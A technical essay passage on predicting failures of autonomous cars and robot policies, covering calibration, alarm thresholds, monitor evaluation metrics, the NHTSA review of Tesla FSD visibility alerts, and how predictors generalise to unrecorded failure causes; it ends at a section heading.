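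The scores must also be accurate probabilities on the balanced data. Kuhn uses the output of the network's last layer as the failure probability, despite warning elsewhere in the thesis that such an output is not a proper probability. The problem is worst near the top of the scale. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to true risks of 22 and 74 percent here, but on a balanced test set the two would be almost indistinguishable.

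### The risk at which acting pays

A warning that is right 1.6 percent of the time may still be worth acting on if the response is cheap. Let c be the cost of a false alarm, L the loss from a failure, and e the share of that loss that acting averts. With a failure probability of p, the expected losses are

acting: (1 − p)c + p(1 − e)L

not acting: pL.

Acting is better when (1 − p)c is less than peL, which means

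p > c / (c + eL).

In the car example that opens the discussion of confidence, e = 1 and L = 99c, so the threshold for stopping is 1 percent. A score of 0.9, corrected to 2.4 percent, would justify stopping. But if the warning comes so late that stopping averts only a fifth of the loss, e falls to 0.2, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 19.8), or 4.8 percent, and the car should drive on.

Acting on every warning for an hour costs about 54c and averts 0.86eL, so it is worthwhile if eL is more than about 63 times c. This condition averages over all warnings, and acting on the weakest ones can still cost more than it saves, so it is better to apply the threshold to each window.

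L is the loss from whatever event the training labels count as a failure. If that event is a disengagement, L is much smaller than the loss from a crash. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision if the human had not taken over. If that held for the car in the example, L would be roughly a fifth of the loss from a collision. The figure for automatic disengagements is less clear.

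The rule compares p with a fixed number, so the predictor has to be calibrated. About 1 percent of the windows it rates at 1 percent risk should end in failure. If it always predicts half the true risk, a car with a threshold of 1 percent won't act on true risks between 1 and 2 percent. Checking calibration at such low risks takes a lot of data, because 1,000 independent windows with a true risk of 1 percent could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 16 failures.

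### Three measures of a monitor

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose to measure directly what a monitor does to the system around it. They score everything that follows a prediction twice, once for safety and once for progress on the task, and average three differences over the conditions in which the system should work:

safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

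residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor

availability cost = progress without the monitor − progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system. If every error is equally harmful and every false alarm reduces availability by the same amount, the three measures can be converted to familiar rates. Safety gain divided by the share of predictions that are wrong is the share of failures caught, and residual hazard divided by the same share is the miss rate. Availability cost divided by the share of predictions that are correct is the false positive rate. In the running example, the safety gain is 0.86/360 (about 0.0024), the residual hazard is 0.0004 and the availability cost is 0.15. Unlike the miss rate and false positive rate, these figures depend on how rare failures are.

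Guerin and colleagues used a simulated car to show how much a monitor's evaluation depends on the scoring method. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its object detector finds someone in a danger zone ahead. A monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if a detected object appears too suddenly to be plausible. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, and scored the monitor in two ways.

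| Scored on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first method, the monitor looks good, catching about three quarters of the frames with detector errors, with a false positive rate that works out at about 9 percent. By the second, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80 percent. Many of the errors it caught would not have led to an accident, and one false alarm early in a run meant losing all the frames after it.

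The 80 percent is partly due to the simulation, in which a stopped car never starts again. A real car could drive on after a few seconds. But the simulated car stopped instantly, which inflates the monitor's safety gain. There were also only about eight accidents in all.

False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. In another of their tests, a drone looks for an emergency landing site, and the monitor can reject candidates. If it rejects the only good one, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is, and the safety gain can be negative.

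AUROC doesn't account for how common failures are or the downsides of responding to a warning. It also gives most of its weight to false positive rates that are too high for use in a car. Suppose predictor A ranks every failure above 90 percent of the successes but below the other 10 percent, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Predictor B ranks half of the failures above every success and scores the rest at random, for an AUROC of 0.75. With one failure an hour, A catches no failures until it also raises about 36 false alarms an hour, while B can catch half of the failures without any false alarms.

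The share of failures caught at a false positive rate near 0.24 percent would be more informative. The BMW test set is too small to measure it, because with about 260 undisturbed sequences, a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 0.4 percent. But undisturbed driving is easy to record, and at a rate of 0.24 percent, 12 hours of it should produce about ten false alarms, enough for a rough estimate.

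### Slowing down

Some responses need almost no lead time. Shifting weight from one sensor to another, as Kuhn did for an object detector, takes effect in the same frame, and a false alarm reduces accuracy only slightly.

A car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared slows from 50 to 30 km/h in under three seconds. It then needs 64 percent less distance to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Driving at 30 km/h instead of 50 for ten seconds adds about four seconds to the trip. At 54 false alarms an hour, the total delay is three or four minutes per hour, which is annoying but perhaps tolerable. Braking from 50 km/h to a complete stop at the same rate takes seven seconds, which is the BMW predictor's entire tested lead time.

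In an invented example, all losses are measured in seconds of delay, and a failure is as bad as an hour's delay. If slowing down adds 4 seconds and averts 30 percent of the loss, its threshold is 4/(4 + 1,080), or about 0.4 percent. If stopping at the roadside adds 60 seconds and averts 90 percent, its threshold is 1.8 percent. A score of 0.7 from the balanced predictor corresponds to a true risk of 0.65 percent, so the car should slow down. At a score of 0.9, or 2.4 percent, stopping is better than driving on, but slowing down is still slightly better than stopping. Stopping becomes the best choice at about 2.5 percent, so a car with several responses needs more than one threshold.

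Ferreira and colleagues also argue that an emergency braking rule that stopped the car for every object its sensors picked up would be too conservative. Their example car stops for a pedestrian but only slows slightly for a moving vehicle. Kuhn describes a model car, built by Richter and Roy, that switched to slower, safer driving whenever a novelty detector flagged a hallway as unfamiliar. The detector flagged every new hallway, and the car avoided collisions. After retraining on recordings from those hallways, the car could drive faster there without more collisions. However, the new buildings often looked very different from the old ones, for instance in floor colour, which made them easy to detect as new.

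### Choosing another route

A robot that predicts a failure further ahead can avoid that part of the route. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) presents CPIP, a planner that does this. Its map is a network of places joined by paths, each with an expected travel time and a probability that the robot will get through. The planner searches for the route with the lowest expected cost, including recovery from failures.

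Suppose a robot can take a corridor in 60 seconds or a detour in 80, and getting stuck adds 300 seconds. If the risk of getting stuck is 1 percent on both routes, the expected times are 63 and 83 seconds, so the robot takes the corridor. If the corridor's risk rises to 20 percent, its expected time becomes 120 seconds and the robot takes the detour. The detour becomes faster once the corridor's risk exceeds about 8 percent. The planner needs no separate alarm threshold because the travel times and recovery time determine one.

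CPIP distinguishes two classes of failure. A catastrophic failure, such as a collision, ends the task even if a human steps in. The robot can continue with help after a non-catastrophic failure, such as getting stuck behind a phantom obstacle. The causes within each class can vary widely, and nobody has to list them in advance.

The robot estimates the risk of a failure F from a camera image x in two stages. If u stands for the image features linked to perception errors, then

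P(F | x) = ∫ P(F | u) P(u | x) du.

The first stage predicts where the robot's stereo depth estimates will be wrong. Much like Rabiee and Biswas's earlier predictor, it learns from comparisons with a depth camera, which provide many labels without any crashes. The second stage learns which of these errors lead to navigation failures, using real failures that a human operator marks by intervening. These examples are few, but the second stage has much less to learn from them because it receives only the parts of the image that the first stage flagged.

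The second stage has two networks. One takes all the flagged patches in their original positions and estimates the probability of each class of failure. The other checks each patch separately for a likely cause, which the software then tracks from frame to frame. The robot uses the first network's estimate only if the second has found at least one cause for the same class of failure. Requiring this agreement should reduce false alarms, though Rabiee and colleagues did not measure its effect separately.

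The robot keeps a running estimate of the risk on each path. Write l for the logarithm of the odds of failure, with l₀ for its value before the robot has seen anything. After the observation at time t, which gives a failure probability pₜ,

lₜ = log[pₜ/(1 − pₜ)] + lₜ₋₁ − l₀.

The formula subtracts l₀ because each new prediction already includes the initial risk, which would otherwise count again at every visit. If the initial risk is 1 percent and the predictor gives 20 percent, the estimate becomes 20 percent. A second prediction of 20 percent raises the odds to 0.25 × 0.25 × 99 ≈ 6.2, or a probability of 86 percent, because each prediction is far above the initial risk.

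That is too confident if the same glass wall caused both warnings, since the second adds little new information. The subtraction also works only if l₀ matches the share of failures in the predictor's training data. If the predictor was trained on balanced data, a score of 20 percent is evidence against a failure, but a formula that uses an initial risk of 1 percent would count it as strong evidence for one.

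Rabiee and colleagues tested CPIP in places the robot had not seen during training: a simulated city, an indoor maze of 60 square metres, and a building floor of more than 400 square metres. They compared it with a planner that counts past failures on each path, so it has to fail somewhere before it learns to avoid that place. The last two columns show how many of the failures each method avoided.

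| Test | Tasks | Completed, CPIP | Completed, counting | Avoided, CPIP | Avoided, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Building floor, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |

In the simulated city, CPIP had 3 failures, 82 percent fewer than the counting method's 17. On tasks that both methods completed, CPIP took on average within 4 percent of the time needed by an ideal planner that knew the true risks, so it did not avoid failures by taking long detours. The counting method took 22 percent longer than the ideal planner in the maze, where it lost time getting stuck, but was close to the ideal elsewhere.

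The two-stage design seems to matter, because a single network that predicted failures directly from whole images did about as well as CPIP in the simulated training environment but clearly worse in the new one. CPIP's predictor was right more than 70 percent of the time for both classes of failure, and most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from the training examples.

But failures were common in these tests. The researchers filled the courses with obstacles of many textures and materials, including reflective ones, and the simulated city had 78 failures to avoid in 100 tasks. With so many failures to prevent, a few unnecessary detours hardly matter. If only one trip in a thousand would fail, the same predictor might send the robot on far more detours than the failures justify. A false warning could also persist, because a robot that avoids a path collects no new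 evidence about it.

### Alerting a human

Handing control to a human takes the most lead time. A driver who has not been watching the road can need much longer than the BMW predictor's seven seconds to regain control, so e may be small. False alarms probably reduce e further, because at nearly one a minute, most drivers would learn to ignore the warnings.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns this kind of response. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the degradation detection system in Full Self-Driving (FSD) failed to detect the poor visibility, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

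Tesla began developing an update to the system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal Arizona crash to NHTSA. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also believes its count of the crashes may be incomplete, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented a uniform search for them. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the preliminary investigation.

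We cannot calculate the system's miss rate from the nine crashes, because NHTSA selected only crashes and so left out every case in which the system warned in time and the driver avoided one. The crashes also provide no data on false alarms. On July 2, 2026, NHTSA requested the missing figures in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a deadline of August 12. It asked for the miles driven with FSD each month, and for counts of correct warnings, false alarms, misses, and cases in which no warning was needed or given, for two components called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker.

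In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the sizes of these components' training sets and their classification thresholds, so it apparently expects them to be trained classifiers. The letter does not establish that Tesla trained them on FSD's own errors. They may only detect poor visibility, whether or not FSD would fail in it.

NHTSA asks several questions about lead time: how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the moment FSD switches off. Fast detection is of little use if the alert comes late or the driver does not notice it.

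The agency also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether these changes led to more missed detections, as raising a threshold normally would. It asks, too, about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes each false alarm less of a nuisance, which lowers c. But if fewer drivers notice it, e falls too, and the change may do more harm than good even if the detector's accuracy stays the same.

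## How well does a predictor trained on past failures work in new conditions?

Any estimate of a warning's value assumes that the predictor will catch the same share of failures in use as in its tests. This assumption is reasonable if the new conditions resemble the old ones. In most experiments the conditions are similar because the test failures come from the same robots, places and months as the training failures. The BMW predictor, for example, was never tested on takeovers outside the Munich area.

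### Three kinds of new failure

A failure can be new to a predictor in several ways, so it helps to distinguish the cause (whatever made the controller err) from the symptom (any sign of trouble in the predictor's input).

A familiar cause of failure can appear in an unfamiliar scene. Suppose a predictor has learned from cases around Munich in which low sun hid a pedestrian from the detector, and the car then meets low sun in Lisbon. The buildings and road markings are different, but the glare still washes out part of the image. The predictor can recognise the danger if it has learned what glare looks like, but will probably miss it if it has only learned to recognise the Munich streets where glare was common.

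A new cause can also produce a familiar symptom. If a worn steering joint makes a car drift and correct itself, the records may contain nothing about steering joints, but they probably contain other takeovers that followed jerky steering. A predictor that reads the car's motion can then warn without information about the cause, but only after the jerky steering has begun, which may be late.

The failures that are hardest to predict have a new cause and no familiar symptom. Suppose a truck has a photograph of an empty road across its rear doors, and the detector mistakes it for the real road. The image is sharp, the planned path is smooth, and the detector's internal activity is much the same as on an open road. The predictor has no basis for a warning because all its inputs resemble those from successful driving. Other failures do have a visible sign, such as a type of vehicle never recorded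 before, but the predictor's training data contains no past failure that links this sign to danger.

The same failure can belong in different categories for different predictors. Glare is an obvious symptom for a predictor that reads camera images, but it may be undetectable for one that reads planned paths.

### How many failures go unrecorded?

If a failure happens at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre, the chance that a fleet drives d kilometres without recording it is

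P(none) = e^(−λd).

If a failure happens on average once per 10 million km, the chance of recording no examples of it in 5 million km of testing is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. A 95 percent chance of recording at least one takes about 30 million km. One example is very little to train on, and it can't be used for both training and testing. A 95 percent chance of recording at least ten takes about 157 million km.

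One rare kind of failure hardly matters, but there may be many. Suppose a car can fail in 1,000 different ways, each of which happens on average once per 10 million km. Together they cause a failure about every 10,000 km, so a fleet that has driven 5 million km will have recorded about 500 failures. About 607 of the 1,000 kinds will be missing from this training set, and the next failure has a 61 percent chance of being one of those.

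In practice, nobody knows how many kinds there are or how often each occurs. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, avoids the need to know. If N is the number of recorded failures and N₁ is the number that are the only one of their kind, then

P(next failure is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁ / N.

The reason is that exactly N₁ of the N recorded failures are the only one of their kind, so each of these would be new if it were compared with the rest of the records. If the next failure is like a random one from the records, its chance of being new is roughly N₁/N. In the example with 1,000 kinds, about 303 of the 500 recorded failures would be the only one of their kind, and 303/500 is again 61 percent.

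BMW's test drives produced 2,549 disengagements. If 127 of them were each the only one of their kind, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next disengagement is of a new kind would be 127/2,549, or about 5 percent. The number 127 is invented, because no breakdown by cause has been published.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one kind of failure. It approaches 100 percent if every junction is a separate kind, because almost every failure is then unique, but it may be close to zero if "problem with another road user" is a single kind. For a failure predictor, two failures should count as the same kind if training on one helps to predict the other, which engineers would have to find out by experiment.

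The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same. A figure of 5 percent would apply to more driving around Munich with the same software and drivers, but not to the fleet's first winter in northern Norway. The estimate does not measure harm either, because the unseen 5 percent of failures could cause most of the deaths or none of them.

### The curse of rarity

Rare failures are hard to learn from even when they are recorded. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that dangerous events are so rare, and depend on so many variables, that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They think the shape of the distribution is irrelevant to the problem, although others often call it a "long tail" problem. They report that in safety-critical perception, ordinary examples often outnumber the important ones by more than a million to one. The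 usual methods for rebalancing data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

They support the argument with a theorem about how neural networks train. For each example, training calculates a correction to the network, and it then averages the corrections over many examples. Let p be the share of examples that are safety-critical. Suppose the corrections from ordinary examples average out to zero. Leaving those examples out then keeps the average the same but removes their noise. If the squared corrections are also equally large on average for both types of example, including the ordinary ones multiplies the variance by at least

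1 / p.

If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so ordinary training would need at least a million times as much data for the same precision. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential because they measure rarity by the logarithm of 1/p. They consider the equal-size assumption most plausible at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random.

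The rarity of failures in driving data is much less of a problem for a failure predictor, because its training examples can be selected. Kuhn, for example, used equal numbers of disengagements and undisturbed sequences. Ordinary driving is also useful, since the predictor has to learn to recognize success. But selecting examples only helps with failures that someone has recorded.

Liu and Feng also point out that one misclassified frame may be harmless, while several in a row can cause an accident but are much rarer. A predictor that learns from harmless single errors, as Rabiee and Biswas's did with the robot's shadow, partly avoids this shortage of training examples.

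### Equal scores, different predictors

Two predictors can both score well in testing and still behave differently in new conditions. Suppose a pedestrian detector has failed only in low sun, and every frame from those failures has both an overexposed patch and long shadows. One predictor learns to detect overexposure and another learns to detect long shadows. They give the same warnings on every recorded frame, so no score based on those frames can distinguish them. But only the overexposure predictor warns when the car leaves a tunnel at noon, and only the shadow predictor warns, falsely, when the car drives with the evening sun behind it.

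This can happen with any finite set of records. Training and testing evaluate a predictor g only at the recorded inputs, so replacing g(x) with 1 − g(x) at every other input would not change the score. The outputs at those other inputs depend on the network's design and random starting values. More driving in low sun would not distinguish the two predictors above, but a single drive through a tunnel might.

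Podolinsky and colleagues measured how quickly similar scores can diverge for robot arms. They tested each method on new attempts at its training tasks and on new tasks. The table shows their early-detection score, on which guessing gives 20 percent. The last column is for a simpler method that checks whether the robot policy's internal activity is closer to past failures or past successes. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data.

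| LIBERO-X test | VLA-TuG: training → new tasks | SAFE, LSTM version: training → new tasks | Mahalanobis: training → new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 67.9 → 40.2 | 64.6 → 40.4 | 69.6 → 30.6 |
| New combination of familiar parts | 67.0 → 47.0 | 64.7 → 41.2 | 64.4 → 22.3 |
| New skill | 67.8 → 39.0 | 62.5 → 30.1 | 71.2 → 15.9 |

Every method lost at least 20 points in every test. In the new-skill test, the three methods were within nine points of each other on training tasks but 23 points apart on the new skill. The Mahalanobis distance scored best on training tasks but did worse than guessing on the new skill.

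VLA-TuG also classifies failures into ten categories, such as a failed grasp, a failed placement or a lack of progress. On the real robot's training tasks, it scored 171 percent higher than a baseline that always names the most common category, but on a new task it scored only 8 percent higher. On LIBERO-X, the best results were 149 percent above the baseline on training tasks and 79 percent above it on new ones. The measure averages over the categories, so if all ten occurred in the test, the baseline would score 10 percent, and a 79 percent improvement would raise that to only about 18 percent.

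### Rare objects in street images

Kuhn had found a weakness with unfamiliar objects several years earlier, in a study of a network that assigns each pixel of a street image to one of 38 classes. Kuhn trained the network on about 16,000 images from German cities, trained the failure predictor on the network's errors in 16,000 others, and tested both on 4,000 more. The network labelled 94 percent of the test pixels correctly.

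Kuhn compared the predictor with two methods that use no error records. One runs the labelling network ten times with different parts switched off at random. The other, a deep ensemble, runs five networks that started training from different random values. Both methods treat disagreement between the outputs as a sign of error. The scores below combine the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, across all warning thresholds. Random warnings would score about 0.06 for all classes together.

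| Class | Failure predictor | Deep ensemble | Random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 0.440 | 0.408 | 0.373 |
| Cars | 0.452 | 0.360 | 0.350 |
| Small vehicles, such as motorcycles | 0.581 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
| Pedestrians | 0.553 | 0.637 | 0.576 |
| Obstacles and rubbish | 0.765 | 0.821 | 0.806 |
| Normal road surface | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.338 |

The predictor had the best overall score but did worst of the three on pedestrians and obstacles. Kuhn concludes that it is weaker on classes with few training examples, and calls this limitation "inherent to the concept of introspection". This makes sense because a predictor can only learn which visual patterns led to errors if those patterns are in its records. Five networks, by contrast, may disagree about an object because none of them was trained on enough examples of it.

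The scores for individual classes only partly support this explanation. On its own, the predictor had the highest score in 16 of the 31 classes that Kuhn compared. It scored clearly highest on small vehicles but not on roads, buildings and sky, which are common in street images, so rarity cannot be the only reason for its weak results. However, Kuhn left out seven classes, including animals and tractors, because together they made up less than 0.1 percent of the test pixels. The predictor should do worst on these classes, so the comparison may understate the problem.

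Kuhn designed the predictor for familiar conditions, which make up most of a car's driving. Averaging its output with the deep ensemble's raised the overall score to 0.479, so each method apparently catches some errors that the other misses.

### Training on altered copies of a task

More recent work has tried to make the training records more varied. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAFE, the failure predictor for robot arms, still worked with changed images, reworded instructions or both. SAFE computes a risk score from a robot policy's internal activity and compares it with a threshold set from successful attempts.

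A new scene can shift the predictor's scores or make successes and failures score the same. Suppose that at some step successful attempts normally score 0.2, failed ones score 0.7, and the threshold is 0.4. If a cluttered table raises these scores to 0.5 and 0.9, the predictor still ranks the attempts correctly but gives a false alarm on every success. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would fix that. Scores can also fall in a new scene, in which case the predictor misses failures. If clutter instead gives both successes and failures a score of 0.5, no threshold can separate them, and the predictor needs new training.

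SAFECAST addresses both problems with altered copies of familiar tasks. The researchers changed something that should not affect the goal, let the robot try again, and recorded whether it succeeded. In simulation, they added irrelevant objects to the scene or reworded the instruction. On a real robot arm, they also changed backgrounds and objects, and sometimes changed the scene and the wording together. For example, they reworded an instruction to pick up a cube and place it in a bowl as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". When collecting training attempts in simulation, they discarded any in which the arm followed almost the same path as in an earlier attempt with the same task and outcome. They used the altered attempts to train the predictor, set its thresholds, or both.

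The simulated tests used LIBERO-Plus, which varies the LIBERO tasks in many ways. The real-robot tests included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. The F1 scores, which account for both missed failures and false alarms, are averages over a range of thresholds.

| Test | Always warn: F1 | SAFE: F1 | SAFECAST: F1 | SAFE: area | SAFECAST: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
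| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The measure in the last two columns, which Rajaprakash and colleagues call ROC-AUC, differs from the usual AUROC because it covers only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reach. A predictor that always warns scores 0 instead of 0.5, so a value below 0.5 is not necessarily worse than guessing. Resetting the thresholds was enough to raise the measure in all four tests, so it depends on the thresholds as well as on ranking.

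SAFECAST did better than SAFE in every test. The increase in area was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons in all of them except the one with OpenVLA, where the average gain was largest but varied too much between runs. All the tests took place in changed conditions, so they don't measure how much worse SAFE performs there than in familiar conditions.

On the real robot with π0, both methods had a lower F1 than always warning. About 58 percent of those attempts failed, so frequent warnings raise F1. When the researchers set the thresholds to allow false alarms in 10 percent of successes, SAFE's F1 was 0.17, about what random warnings in a tenth of attempts would score. SAFECAST reached 0.30, about the score for random warnings in a fifth of attempts. Its larger area suggests that it also separated failures from successes better, but neither method would be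 much use on that robot.

Most of the improvement in F1 came from training on the altered attempts. With π0 on the real robot, training alone raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.58, new thresholds alone raised it to 0.45, and both together raised it to 0.54.

Some of the gain may come from having more failures. In simulation, SAFE had only 16 failed π0 attempts to learn from, and the altered copies added 15. Giving SAFE another 15 failures from the original scenes would show how much the alterations themselves contributed.

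Changing both images and instructions gave the best peak F1 in simulation for both policies. For OpenVLA, peak F1 was 0.959 with both changes and 0.922 with changed images alone. But for π0, the average area was lower with both changes (0.28) than with changed images (0.47) or changed instructions (0.44), so combining the changes was not better on both measures.

Adding more variety did not reliably help either. The researchers tried three kinds of lighting, three table surfaces, instructions in the passive voice, and instructions such as "do not place it anywhere except on the plate". Training on all these together generally worked less well than training on the original extra objects and rewordings, although the area for π0 improved. The number of training steps stayed the same, so each kind of example got less training as the variety grew. Still, a longer list of alterations does not necessarily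 mean better coverage. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may still do badly on changes unlike those in its training data.

### Leaving out a whole cause

A stricter test would remove every failure with a particular cause from the training data and then check whether the predictor catches those failures. None of the experiments above did this. Podolinsky and colleagues left out tasks and skills, but a robot can misjudge the distance to an object in a new task just as it did in an old one. Rajaprakash and colleagues changed scenes and instructions without sorting the resulting failures by cause. Published tests that leave out whole causes appear rare, so there is little direct evidence about failures with new causes, which are the hardest to predict.

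Some of the data needed to test a predictor on kinds of failure left out of its training already exist. Hans and Adamy sorted interventions in remote driving by cause, so they could train a predictor on the other causes and test it on late braking. Podolinsky and colleagues labelled each failure with one of ten types. These types describe what went wrong rather than why, but leaving out all failed grasps would still be a harder test than leaving out a task. Repeating the test for each type would show which types a predictor can anticipate after training on the others.

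Many records contain too few failures to train a predictor on some causes and test it on others. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues had at most 11 failures to train on for one task and 14 for the other. Splitting 11 failures by cause would leave almost nothing to learn from. Their best monitor scored an AUROC of 0.84 on the first task, with an uncertainty range from 0.64 to 1.00. The other task, stacking cups, accidentally provided something close to such a test, and the monitor missed every failure on the first cup.

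Even a complete set of such tests would cover only recorded causes of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) points out that listing every possible failure is practically infeasible. Good results on the left-out causes would be encouraging, but other causes might have gone unrecorded because they are different, for instance because they leave no visible sign.

### Symptoms that carry over

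The best reason to expect a predictor to work in new conditions is that many causes may lead to the same few symptoms. A robot arm can miss a cup because of a reflection, a worn joint or a badly worded instruction, and each time it may hesitate, jerk or repeat the same movement. A predictor that recognises those movements doesn't need an example of each cause. The Good-Turing estimate would also be lower if it counted symptoms. If only 5 of the 2,549 BMW disengagements had a symptom that appeared in no other, the chance that the next one would have an unseen symptom would be about 0.2 percent.

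*Learning the Noise of Failure* (2021), an early example, describes a classifier that recognises impacts, high accelerations and oscillations in robot tests. The better version detected 97.9 percent of failures. The classifier still worked reasonably well when the researchers reduced the robot-specific noise in the data, which they took as a sign that one model might work for different types of robot. Testing it on another type would have provided stronger evidence.

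Kuhn's work on planned paths also suggests that simple measurements can help predict failures. Kuhn reduced each path planned by a BMW car to two numbers, its length and how sharply it bent. A network that read only these numbers over three seconds predicted disengagements with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.87 for a network that read the whole paths. A network can memorise little about particular streets from two numbers, although a sharp bend may still indicate a junction.

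For robot arms, *FailureSpot* (2026) reports three recurring patterns in failed attempts. In one, the robot keeps planning almost the same movement without making progress. The researchers created training labels automatically from the size and consistency of movements. With further fine-tuning, a predictor for π0 scored 79.4 on training tasks and 75.1 on new ones. Without it, the scores were 42.1 and 30.4. The researchers also found that different robot policies tend to fail in different ways, so a symptom that still signals failure on a new task may not do so with a new controller.

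Podolinsky and colleagues found less encouraging results for three movement-based methods: FailureSpot, ActProbe and STAC, which checks whether a policy's planned movements are consistent over time. On LIBERO-X, their scores generally fell less on new tasks than those of methods that read internal activity, and some even improved. But the movement-based methods predicted failure poorly even on the training tasks, scoring between 12 and 30 where guessing scores 20, so their scores had little room to fall.

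Predictors that read internal activity can also carry over to new conditions. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a predictor for π0 entirely in simulation and used real attempts only to set its thresholds. On the real robot, its area was 0.41, compared with 0.23 for a predictor trained on the smaller set of real attempts. Its F1 was 0.52, below the 0.73 for always warning. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, on failures they created by disturbing successful robot movements. It achieved the best results yet on three real-world collections not in its training data. However, the model mainly checks plans and their execution, and recognising a failed step is easier than predicting one.

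Liu and Feng argue that it must be possible to handle many rare dangers without having met each one, since people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of practice. They suggest that models with better general reasoning could do the same. A person who sees a sofa fall off a truck for the first time knows to brake because they already know a lot about heavy objects. A small predictor trained on a few thousand failures lacks this knowledge unless it can get it from the controller it monitors.

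Kuhn notes that irregular driving can reveal some new failures, but that a car may drive normally into an environment it cannot handle because it has not detected that the environment is new. By the time its steering becomes irregular, there may be no time to respond.

Some failures may not disturb the robot's movements. Rajaprakash and colleagues took tasks in which π0 normally put a bowl on a plate and told it to put the bowl anywhere except on the plate. Its success rate fell from over 90 percent to between 50 and 60 percent, apparently because it often ignored the "except" and repeated the movement it had learned. In those attempts, the arm could move exactly as it had in hundreds of successes.

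## What can be done about failures that were never recorded?

To prepare for unrecorded failures, engineers can train a detector on successes alone and have it flag anything different, which works only if failures look unlike successes. They can also produce artificial failures in a simulator or by editing recordings, but these help only if they look like real failures.

Even a simple task can go wrong in many ways. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* shows six failures by a single controller that had to put a square piece on a peg. The piece slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up tilted in one of three ways, or never left the table. The paper also cites a project whose robot needed about 2,000 attempts, or roughly two hours, to collect enough failures for training. At that rate, collecting failures for 500 tasks would take 1,000 hours.

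### Unfamiliar scenes and scattered plans

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a failure detector for robots that learn from demonstrations. FIPER combines a test for unfamiliar observations with a test for uncertainty in the robot's plans, and it learns only from successful rollouts.

The test for unfamiliar observations uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, so it turns every observation into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The other learns to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful rollouts. If g is the random network and f is its imitator, the score for an observation o is the distance between their outputs:

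s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖.

Suppose that for a familiar table with two blocks, the random network outputs (3, −1) and the imitator outputs (2.9, −1), a distance of 0.1. For a block of an unfamiliar size, the random network outputs (−2, 4), while the imitator, which has never trained on anything similar, outputs (1, 0), a distance of 5. Both networks take the controller's encoding of the observation as input, so the score reflects differences in that encoding, and a few rollouts are enough for training.

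The controllers in these experiments generate their plans partly at random, so FIPER can sample many plans for the same observation and measure how much they scatter. Variance would be a poor measure. If four of eight sampled plans pass an obstacle 10 centimetres to the left and four pass it 10 centimetres to the right, the variance is 100 square centimetres, although both routes may be fine. If the eight plans instead end at eight different points one centimetre apart, the variance is only 5.25, but the controller has not settled on any of them. FIPER therefore sorts the planned positions into bins and calculates the entropy,

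H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of plans in bin i. With bins one centimetre wide, H is 1 for the two clear routes and 3 for the eight scattered plans. FIPER does this separately for each future step and each direction of movement, and adds up the results.

A robot can often cope with one strange image, and its plans may scatter briefly even in a successful rollout. FIPER therefore sums each score over the most recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their limits. It sets these limits from successful rollouts, using conformal prediction or a simpler rule.

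### FIPER and FAIL-Detect

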